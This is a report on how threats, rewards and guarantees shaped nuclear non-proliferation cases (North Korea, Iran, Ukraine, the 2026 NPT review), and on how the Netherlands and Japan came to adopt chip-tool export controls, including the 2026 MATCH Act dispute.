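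The freeze held for eight years, during which North Korea made no new plutonium at the complex. But oil shipments often arrived late, and the builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, although the target for finishing one was 2003. Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly bought enrichment equipment from A. Q. Khan's network. When American officials confronted it in October 2002, the bargain collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

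Miller's research helps explain why American threats had so little effect on North Korea, which hardly traded with the United States and had no American protection to lose. China had far more economic leverage but was unwilling to use it in a way that might bring down a neighbouring government.

### Iran after the 2015 agreement

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970. After its secret nuclear sites were discovered, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of this enriched uranium, and to accept closer inspections. In return, the other countries would lift many of their sanctions. Under these limits, Iran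 would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months.

Inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

| Date | What changed | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Other countries lifted sanctions | Kept to the limits under closer inspection |
| May 2018 | The United States left the agreement and began restoring sanctions | Kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in stages |
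| June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |
| September 2025 | UN sanctions returned | Continued to keep inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| February 2026 | Israel and the United States attacked again | Stayed in the treaty, with inspections at the Bushehr power station, where strikes on the perimeter had caused some damage |

Iran therefore kept complying for about a year after losing the main American reward, hoping that European governments would make up for the lost trade. The renewed sanctions were meant to win stricter limits, but Iran's programme grew. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors have been unable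 to check the stockpile since.

Iran's experience has made American promises of rewards less credible. A contributor to the ISSF reviews observed that presidents are tempted to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party. Miller (2019) recommended making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful, with clear legal rules for companies and perhaps government export credits. Those measures would help a country benefit sooner, but they couldn't stop a later president from withdrawing the relief.

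Force has not settled the matter either. The 2026 war led to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that under the draft, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them. The two governments then missed an August deadline for a full agreement, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), and by September they were exchanging strikes again.

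That month the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China and Russia opposed (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Both had voted for the 2006 referral and the sanctions that followed. Either can veto new sanctions, so the great-power cooperation that once helped enforce the treaty is missing in the case that most needs it.

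In November 2026 inspectors reported regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran is thought to store enriched uranium (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). The same month Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti (2026), quoted an Iranian committee chairman as saying that several bills for leaving the treaty were ready and awaiting a decision. Iran's foreign ministry insists that the country remains committed to the treaty. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the Bushehr inspections a "low-cost gesture" that keeps diplomacy alive (Al Jazeera, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, 2026).

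Iran probably stays in the treaty partly because it could be attacked again and lose Russian and Chinese support if it left. But a member that keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive material gives its neighbours little of the confidence inspections are supposed to provide.

### What Ukraine received for its warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to take over and maintain the weapons. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia in exchange for fuel for its power stations and American help dismantling missiles and their silos.

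Ukraine also wanted a guarantee that others would defend it. Instead, in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia gave it "assurances". They promised to respect its borders, not to use force against it, and to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, and the last warheads left in 1996.

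Russia broke its promise in the Budapest Memorandum by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain had never promised to fight for Ukraine, so they could send it weapons without entering the war. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council. The memorandum relied on the good faith of the state most likely to attack, and Ukraine could not recover the nuclear weapons it had given up.

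A working deterrent might have been hard for Ukraine to keep in 1994, when its economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow wanted the warheads gone. Still, any state that gives up weapons now has good reason to ask for more than written assurances. Ukraine has stayed in the treaty despite suffering the kind of attack that a government might use to justify leaving. It relies on Western arms and money, which it would endanger by trying to build a bomb.

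### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members review it about every five years. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed document. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said an important reason was a sentence that permanently ruled out an Iranian bomb. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticising Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

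Members could not agree on even the least controversial part, improving the review process. The United States proposed a separate decision on this, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear powers did work together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Many other members objected, with some justification. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

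The failure changed no member's legal obligations, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards. But she also warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others will keep their promises indefinitely. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judged that support for the treaty was still strong in words but weak in practice. Governments have complained about slow disarmament for decades without leaving, so the three failed conferences are better evidence of resentment than of imminent withdrawals.

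### Threats, rewards, guarantees or lack of interest

Lack of interest in nuclear weapons explains why more members joined and stayed than any other reason. Gheorghe counts more than thirty states that have ever sought the bomb, which implies that at least 150 of the treaty's 191 parties never have. Many had no enemy that would justify the expense, or no realistic way to build a bomb. Some of this restraint depends on the treaty, since a country that trusts the inspections of its neighbours has less reason to start a programme of its own.

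States can also lose interest in nuclear weapons without a new reward from the United States. Sweden had skilled scientists and was close to the Soviet Union, but it gave up its weapons research in the 1960s as its military came to prefer spending the money on conventional forces. Its leaders may also have expected American help in a war, though they had no formal guarantee. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, after Cuban troops had begun to leave Angola and the Soviet threat had receded.

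Among countries that wanted the bomb and had the means to build it, American protection combined with a threat to remove it has the best record. It helped stop West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan from building one, though Washington had to keep watching Taiwan and reassuring South Korea. Rewards brought in reluctant members and froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight years, but they were less reliable because either side could stop delivering. Threats of sanctions probably deterred some governments that traded heavily with the United States or needed its aid. Washington had much less to withhold from North Korea and Iran, so it had to offer them something new, persuade other countries to apply pressure, or use force.

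## How the Netherlands and Japan came to restrict chip-making tools, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, the Netherlands and Japan restricted sales of chip-making machines that Chinese companies wanted to buy. Both governments said they acted for their own security, but there is little sign that either planned to stop these sales before the United States asked. The United States had leverage because both countries are allies that rely on its protection, and their toolmakers use American technology. American pressure best explains when they acted, though their own interests explain more about how far they went.

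### Why toolmakers in three countries matter

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted material and check the result. American companies dominate several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection equipment, but Dutch and Japanese companies dominate lithography, the printing step. In 2019 they had more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

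A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML makes EUV machines, but both ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make immersion machines. A factory without EUV can still make some advanced chips by exposing each layer several times (multi-patterning), but this is slower and costs more.

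CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Dutch and Japanese firms had little reason to compete in markets that American firms dominated, because developing rival machines would cost billions of dollars. If the Americans had to leave China, however, the Chinese market alone might justify the expense. Washington therefore wanted its allies to stop sales of their best lithography machines to China and to keep their companies from supplying substitutes for the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

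### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* describes the American campaign against the sale. The US Commerce Department first looked for a legal way to block it, but an audit found that the machine's American content was below the de minimis rule's 25 per cent threshold.

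American officials then turned to the Dutch government. Defence officials from the two countries met several times to discuss the military risks, and in June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, a senior American official also warned the Dutch that year that selling China such machines was not how "good allies" behaved. The official pointed out that ASML depended on American parts, a remark CEPA calls a thinly disguised threat.

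ASML's licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology. The Dutch government did not issue a new licence in the following weeks, and the $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands.

The Dutch had approved the sale before Washington objected, so American intervention very probably changed the outcome. It is harder to say whether the threat or the intelligence report mattered more, because the Dutch government doesn't discuss individual licences. ASML lost little at first. It gave up the sale of one machine but still expected its total sales to China to grow in 2020, because it could keep shipping older models. But it also gave up later EUV sales, which would probably have been worth much more.

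### Washington acts first

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rules covered processors of the 16-nanometre generation or better and set similar limits for memory chips. They listed 11 types of equipment used only for chips this advanced and in effect banned selling this equipment to Chinese-owned factories. Chinese factories could still buy more general equipment, but only if they made no advanced chips. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help with advanced chip production in China.

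The administration had consulted its allies but did not wait for them. According to CSIS, it went first because Chinese companies, expecting new controls, were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it would not bear itself. Research by Martin and Mastanduno suggests that accepting those costs first should have helped win the allies' cooperation.

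Imposing the controls first was also a gamble, because American companies had to give up sales at once and their competitors could take the business if the allies refused to follow. According to CSIS, an American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

### The understanding of January 2023

The United States had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls well before October 2022, according to *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson, 2023). In talks with the Dutch, American officials first tried to work through a U.S.-EU trade and technology council, but the EU has no authority over its members' national security. They then appealed to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Dutch would not sign anything that singled out China. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje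 Schreinemacher, said her government "will not copy the American measures one-to-one", according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can't blindly follow US diktat*.

President Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately in January 2023. On 27 January officials from the three countries reached an agreement in Washington, but their governments did not publish it. Some officials told CSIS that it was more an "understanding" than a formal deal because they had not settled all the details. People who knew its terms said it restricted advanced lithography machines and stopped Dutch and Japanese companies from supplying replacements for banned American equipment. Fortune (2023) reported that ASML said it had not seen the details.

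The secrecy was partly for the allies' benefit. Japan and the Netherlands feared Chinese retaliation, a person familiar with the talks said, according to Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned that China "won't just swallow this". For similar reasons, each government planned to write its own rules instead of adopting the American ones. The arrangement made it easier for both governments to present the controls as their own, but outsiders could not tell what each had promised.

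In *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion*, an article based largely on Politico's reporting, van Gerven (2023) makes the best-known case that the agreement was coerced. Van Gerven argued that the Dutch had to either write their own controls, perhaps with some discretion, or have Washington block ASML's exports under the foreign direct product rule. But as Swanson explains, the October 2022 version of that rule covered foreign-made chips, not the machines that make them, so the threat must have been to extend the rule to machines. The Dutch had good reason to take this possibility seriously, because Washington had just extended the rule to new kinds of chips.

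The understanding also addressed a Dutch and Japanese worry that foreign competitors would replace their companies if they left the Chinese market. ASML's only serious competitor in immersion machines was Nikon, and Japan planned to limit Nikon in much the same way as the Netherlands would limit ASML. Each government could therefore restrict its own company knowing that the other company could not take the orders. In December 2022 the United States had also put China's leading lithography company, SMEE, on the Entity List, which made it harder for SMEE to buy foreign parts. CSIS thinks this probably helped to win Dutch and Japanese support. SMEE's machines were already more than 15 years behind, so the benefit to ASML and Nikon was mainly protection against a future competitor.

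### Two control lists that don't name China

Japan announced its controls on 31 March 2023 and the Netherlands published its own on 30 June. Both cover exports to many countries, but their licence terms leave little doubt that China was the main concern.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | October 2022 | 23 July 2023 | 1 September 2023 |
| Main additions | 11 types of advanced equipment | 23 items: 11 for deposition, 4 for lithography, 3 for etching, 3 for cleaning, 1 for heat treatment and 1 for inspection | ASML's newer immersion machines and some equipment from ASM, another Dutch toolmaker |
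| Destinations | China | All countries | All countries outside the EU |
| Sales to China | Refusal expected for Chinese-owned factories | Separate licence for each sale, or a bulk licence for an established customer | Government decides case by case |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation |

The counts of Japanese items come from the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024). *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumoto and Zhang, 2023) reports that Japan's controls raised the number of restricted categories of chip-making equipment from 10 to 33. Japanese companies can use broad bulk licences to ship to trusted countries such as the United States, but not to China. Hogan Lovells counts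 42 countries and territories with a simpler procedure, including South Korea and Taiwan.

Japan brought immersion machines under control with a small change to a formula. The Wassenaar list covers a lithography machine if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Officials estimate this size by multiplying the wavelength of the light by a constant and dividing by the machine's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light its lens can focus. Wassenaar's constant is 0.35, and Japan's new entry uses 0.25. For an immersion machine with an aperture of 1.35:

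193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres, so Wassenaar does not cover it

193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres, so Japan does

An older machine that uses the same light without water has an aperture of about 0.93. Even with Japan's constant, the result is 52 nanometres, so the machine stays off the list. Japan could have asked Wassenaar to change its own constant instead, but Russia would almost certainly have vetoed the change.

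The Dutch regulation also uses a limit of 45 nanometres but adds a test of overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns one layer with the next. It covers machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, according to the text in the Staatscourant, the Dutch government gazette (*Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023). ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models needed a licence, but the slightly older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i did not. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* cites a Reuters report that the United States was not satisfied.

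Neither list bans exports outright. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that companies could keep exporting if the buyer would not use the equipment for military purposes, and that he expected the controls to have a limited effect on them. The Dutch government can withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy.

### What China bought during the delay

The Dutch controls took effect almost 11 months after the American ones. ASML could still ship some machines under existing licences until the end of 2023, so Chinese customers had nearly 15 months to buy equipment they expected to lose access to.

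Chinese customers bought more from ASML while the restrictions were being put in place. China accounted for 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022, according to CEPA, and became its second-largest market in 2023, according to Fortune (2024). By September 2024, Domino Theory, an online magazine, put China's share at 49 per cent. It doesn't give the period, but such a high figure probably covers a few months of sales rather than a full year.

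Weaker demand elsewhere may have contributed to the rise in China's share of ASML's sales, but it is unlikely to explain most of it. Suppose ASML sold China 14 of every 100 units in 2022 and sales to everyone else then fell by a third, from 86 to about 57. For China's share to reach 49 per cent, its purchases would still have to rise to about 55 units, nearly four times as many. But the figures include older machines that no government restricted, and there is no reliable public total for the controlled machines that China stockpiled.

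Some of the purchases may have broken an informal agreement. According to a book by the journalists Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc, the Dutch and American governments had privately agreed that ASML would deliver only a limited number of DUV machines that it had already promised to customers. The book alleges that ASML sold more, and that Rutte told its chief executive, Peter Wennink, that the company was entering dangerous territory (as reported by 3DTested). If the claims are right, ASML embarrassed both governments. Near the end of 2023, ASML cancelled some shipments to China at the Biden administration's request, although it had licences for three machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *US officials pressured ASML to cancel shipments of high-end chipmaking gear* (2024).

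The stockpiled machines weakened the controls. Huawei and SMIC used multi-patterning on immersion machines to make more advanced chips than these machines normally produce. Chinese companies had also stockpiled chips before the American rules of October 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used some of them to train an AI model that it released in May 2024.

If the three governments had announced their rules together, China would have had less time to buy Dutch and Japanese machines. But Washington might then have waited many months to restrict its own exports, and Chinese companies were already stockpiling American equipment. A temporary Dutch and Japanese freeze on the most important machines would probably have been better while officials wrote the permanent rules. The two governments would have needed to settle the main terms much sooner than they did.

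### The Netherlands takes over licensing for two machines

In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to the two immersion models that the Dutch had left out. It set the de minimis threshold at zero for machines bound for factories that made advanced chips, so the 25 per cent test that had protected the EUV sale in 2018 no longer helped ASML. Washington would waive this requirement if the exporting country put the machines on its own control list.

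On 7 September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring licences to export ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines. ASML (2024) said it would now apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. It called this a "technical change" and did not change its financial forecasts. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said that new technology had increased the security risks of exporting these machines, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

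Both explanations are plausible. Chinese companies had shown they could make advanced chips with these models, so the Dutch had a stronger security reason to control them than in 2023. The Dutch could also regain authority over a Dutch company at little extra commercial cost, since ASML already needed a licence. The offer was also partly a threat, because Washington had created the licence requirement it was offering to remove.

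The American and Dutch governments were also arguing about maintenance. Lithography machines need regular adjustments, software updates and new parts, and ASML was still servicing equipment it had sold to China before the restrictions. In April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop this work. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, objected that the company would then lose track of where its machines were and what customers were doing with them.

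In the summer of 2024, several news reports said that Washington was threatening to use the foreign direct product rule if the Dutch did not act. ASML lost $43 billion in market value in one day in July after news that the United States was considering more controls. In September the Dutch government clarified that its licence requirement also covered spare parts and software updates for restricted machines. This let it limit maintenance, though it could still approve the work.

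### The exemption of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the United States carried out a version of this threat but exempted the Netherlands and Japan. The Bureau of Industry and Security had found that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made tools that relied on American technology. It created two new foreign direct product rules. One covers certain advanced tools going to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools for specific companies on the Entity List that the US government associates with advanced chipmaking.

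The 33 exempt countries are 25 members of the European Union plus Australia, Britain, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* (2024), which reproduces the official list. Cyprus and Malta are the only EU members missing. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and Malaysia are also absent, although all five are involved in making chips or chip equipment.

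The bureau said that the exempt governments belonged to international export control groups and had the legal power to control the most important tools. South Korea met both conditions but was not exempted, so these conditions don't fully explain Washington's choices. Washington also exempted many countries that make few chip tools and had adopted nothing comparable to the Dutch or Japanese measures, so matching controls were not a requirement.

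For the advanced tools that the Netherlands and Japan already controlled, the exemption mainly saved their companies from needing a second licence. It was more valuable for the wider range of tools covered by the second rule, because a Dutch or Japanese company could often sell an ordinary machine to a listed Chinese factory without a US licence, while an American competitor would need one. The United States therefore left open part of the gap it had tried to close in January 2023, perhaps because forcing close allies to comply would have endangered the cooperation it already had.

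### How much was coercion?

Official statements don't settle the question, because both governments had reasons to describe the controls as independent security decisions, whatever had prompted them. The Netherlands based its regulation on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows national controls only for public security or human rights. A Dutch minister who said the government was giving in to American pressure would have weakened that legal basis. Japan had a diplomatic reason to deny a connection to American policy. The day before Japan's foreign minister left for Beijing, Nishimura said that Japan had not coordinated its controls with the United States, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023). His denial is hard to believe after the January talks and months of American lobbying.

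The Dutch and Japanese governments could already restrict chip tools without passing a new law. Japan only had to amend a ministerial ordinance, and the Dutch trade minister could add items to a national control list by ministerial order. Neither government used these powers against immersion lithography machines until the United States asked. A shared interest in slowing China's military was therefore not enough by itself to make them act.

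But it probably made them more willing to listen. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment* summarises the Dutch government's stated aims in March 2023, which included preventing military use, avoiding long-term dependence on other countries and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The last two would have made sense without American involvement. American support for Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion had also increased Dutch confidence in Washington, according to CSIS, while Europeans were becoming more wary of China.

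Japan accepted a much longer list than the Netherlands, and there is less evidence that Washington threatened it directly. On the interests view, this would be because Japan feared China more. The longer list is weak evidence for that view, however, because Japanese companies make many more kinds of chip equipment than Dutch companies do. It is more informative to compare how the two countries treated similar machines. Japan's list covered all immersion machines in July 2023, while the Netherlands left out two ASML models until September 2024. But ASML sold far more of these machines than Nikon did, so the Netherlands also had more to lose.

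The two omitted models also show that American pressure had limits. In 2023 the Dutch could refuse part of what Washington wanted, even though Washington might have used the foreign direct product rule. They added the models only after the United States had imposed its own licence requirement and Chinese companies had shown what the machines could do. The threat of American action seems to have produced a partial agreement, which the Dutch completed once the sales would be controlled even if they refused.

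American leverage grew. In 2018 Washington had no legal way to stop an EUV sale, but by December 2024 it claimed authority over almost any advanced chip tool that contained a chip. No ally had a comparable power to use in return. But the United States still relied on Dutch and Japanese officials to decide individual applications, and no published agreement obliged them to refuse any particular sale.

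## Whether the chip-tool alignment has lasted, 2025 and 2026

The Netherlands and Japan kept their 2023 controls on chip-making tools through 2025 and 2026, but the Dutch have refused the much stricter controls that many members of the US Congress now want. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to stop most sales of advanced tools to China, and if they did not, the United States would apply the restrictions to their companies. In early December 2026 the bill was part of the negotiations over the annual US defence bill, and the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to try to stop it.

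### The controls already in place

At first the Dutch extended their controls. In January 2025 the government announced that exporters would need a licence for some of the measuring and inspection equipment that chipmakers use to find defects. The rule took effect on 1 April, and ASML expected no further effect on its business. The Netherlands was already exempt from the American rules of December 2024, so it faced no immediate penalty. In May 2025 it also joined the other EU governments in accepting the common controls that Russia had blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

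Neither the Netherlands nor Japan has announced that it is relaxing its 2023 rules. Sales to China are the best public clue to how strictly the two governments apply them. A House committee chaired by John Moolenaar, later a sponsor of the MATCH Act, reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest toolmakers in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Three of the five are American, so looser allied rules can't explain all of these sales. Most of the sales were legal, because the American, Dutch and Japanese governments had mainly restricted equipment for advanced chips.

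Published figures for China's share of ASML's sales in 2025 range from 27 to 33 per cent. The higher figure seems to be its share of new machine sales, while the lower one probably counts all revenue, including servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) reports that ASML has told investors to expect about 20 per cent in 2026. Chinese customers had stockpiled machines earlier, and growing sales elsewhere would reduce China's share even if its purchases stayed the same, so the fall doesn't show that the Dutch became stricter.

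### What the MATCH Act would require

Eleven members of the U.S. House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April 2026. The bill's text begins with tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make in large numbers and to the standard of the market leader. This is a sensible place to start because refusing to sell a machine achieves little if the buyer can get an equally good one at home.

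The bill then names tools that the administration would have to include, among them all immersion DUV lithography machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The Dutch used overlay in 2023 to leave out two of ASML's models, and this wording would rule out a similar compromise.

Allies would need to require a licence for every sale of these tools to a country of concern, and have a policy of refusing the licences. Existing foreign-owned factories in China would be exempt. Allies would also have to refuse almost any equipment, including ordinary machines and parts, to certain Chinese facilities. These include every Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips and the facilities of Huawei, SMIC and Chinese toolmakers. That would close the gap that Washington's December 2024 exemption left for ordinary tools.

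The administration would start talks with allies as soon as the bill became law. It would list the tools and facilities within 60 days and brief Congress on the talks within 90. By day 150 it would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted matching controls or name those that had not. For any country it named, it would have to claim US jurisdiction over the listed tools and restrict their export to China, either directly or by limiting how foreign toolmakers use American components.

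The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. Even 150 days would be faster than in 2023, when Japan took 177 days from the January understanding to bring much narrower controls into force and the Netherlands took 217.

If an ally adopted matching controls later, the administration could lift the American controls but would not have to. If the ally then weakened its rules, the administration would have to reimpose the American controls within 60 days. By the test set out earlier, the bill is a threat, and the only reward it specifies for agreeing is relief from a penalty Congress would have created.

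Four senators introduced a second version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. It keeps the 150-day period but changes how officials would decide to override an ally.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on day 150 | Certify that all allied suppliers comply, or list those that don't | Certify each country separately |
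| Before overriding an ally | Put the country on the list | Certify that diplomacy has failed and that more delay would materially undermine US security |
| Condition for the 90-day extension | Ally is adopting controls "fully aligned" with the American ones, or stricter | Ally is adopting controls with the same practical effect, or stricter |
| View of rewards | Officials must assess incentives | Officials must assess incentives, and agreement with "positive incentives" is the best path |

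The Senate version would probably give the administration more room to hold back. Officials who wanted good relations with China could be slow to certify that further delay would harm American security. The Senate bill contains language favoring rewards for allies, but it provides no money or new market access for them.

By December, congressional leaders were planning to attach the MATCH Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the MATCH Act was too broad. He said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be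 postponed until 2027* (2026), published on 8 December.

### Machines already in China

Chinese companies bought many immersion machines before the Dutch controls took full effect. Those machines would keep running under a ban on new sales but would gradually become less productive under a ban on servicing, so servicing has become one of the most important parts of the dispute.

The Dutch can still approve servicing of restricted machines, but the House bill would make refusal the default for the Chinese facilities it covers. The bill defines servicing to include repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

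In *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), a Dutch member of parliament asked whether a ban would force ASML to break its contracts to maintain machines it has already sold. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said only that the effect would depend on the detailed rules and any exceptions.

Faisal reports that negotiators in Congress later softened this part of the bill, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools but would not be banned from doing so. The change could save some of ASML's income and let its engineers keep seeing how customers use the machines. It would not resolve the Dutch government's main objection, because American officials would still decide what a Dutch company could do.

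### The argument over uniform rules

The bill's sponsors argue that China is exploiting differences between national controls. When an American toolmaker has to refuse a Chinese factory and a Dutch or Japanese competitor does not, the American company loses the sale and the factory still gets its equipment. The sponsors want a "level global playing field". They can also point out that Washington has been asking allies to close these gaps since before 2023, and that Chinese companies have used each delay to stockpile tools.

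The Dutch government says it shares the general concern about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology. In the May answers, Sjoerdsma described Dutch policy as "surgical", with controls aimed at specific security risks and unwanted uses. He said EU law requires the Netherlands to treat countries neutrally and judge each application on its merits, and that an export control is not an export ban. He also objected to one country's law governing exports from another.

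The legal objection is weaker than it first appears, because both versions of the MATCH Act would accept allied policies that had the same practical effect as the American ones. The Netherlands could therefore leave China's name out of its regulations and still refuse nearly every Chinese application. But deciding in advance to refuse would still conflict with the Dutch policy of judging each case on its merits.

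The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, reports that JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of the bill. If China would otherwise provide a fifth of ASML's revenue that year, the cut implies that the company would lose about half its Chinese business. A mild penalty is unlikely to make the Dutch give up some of ASML's most successful products, as Washington is now asking them to do.

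The United States dealt with the Dutch separately in 2023, but the dispute has since spread to other European countries. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination and insisted there was "no leakage" from European controls. That claim is hard to reconcile with the advanced chips that Huawei and SMIC have made on ASML's machines, unless he meant only that exporters were obeying current rules.

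Germany has a commercial reason to support the Dutch because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply important parts to ASML. But the European Commission says it shares the American security aim, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). The disagreement is mostly about how far the controls should go and who should write them.

Japan has been less prominent in the public campaign against the bill, even though the bill could affect Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon. Japan may be objecting in private. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that the Dutch had discussed the bill with other countries but could not disclose the details. Japan's relations with China have also become much worse, which gives it more reason than the Netherlands to avoid a public quarrel with Washington.

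### Pressure from China

The Dutch had already experienced Chinese retaliation in a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a Cold War law to give himself the power to block decisions by Nexperia's management, which he feared was moving technology and production out of Europe. Within days China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of its chips, and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China had started to allow shipments again.

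The United States was also putting pressure on Nexperia. The day before the Dutch order, it had extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, and Wingtech was on the list. Dutch court documents showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch minister denied acting because of American pressure. The case showed the Dutch how quickly a dispute with China over one company could interrupt production across Europe, although it did not involve lithography.

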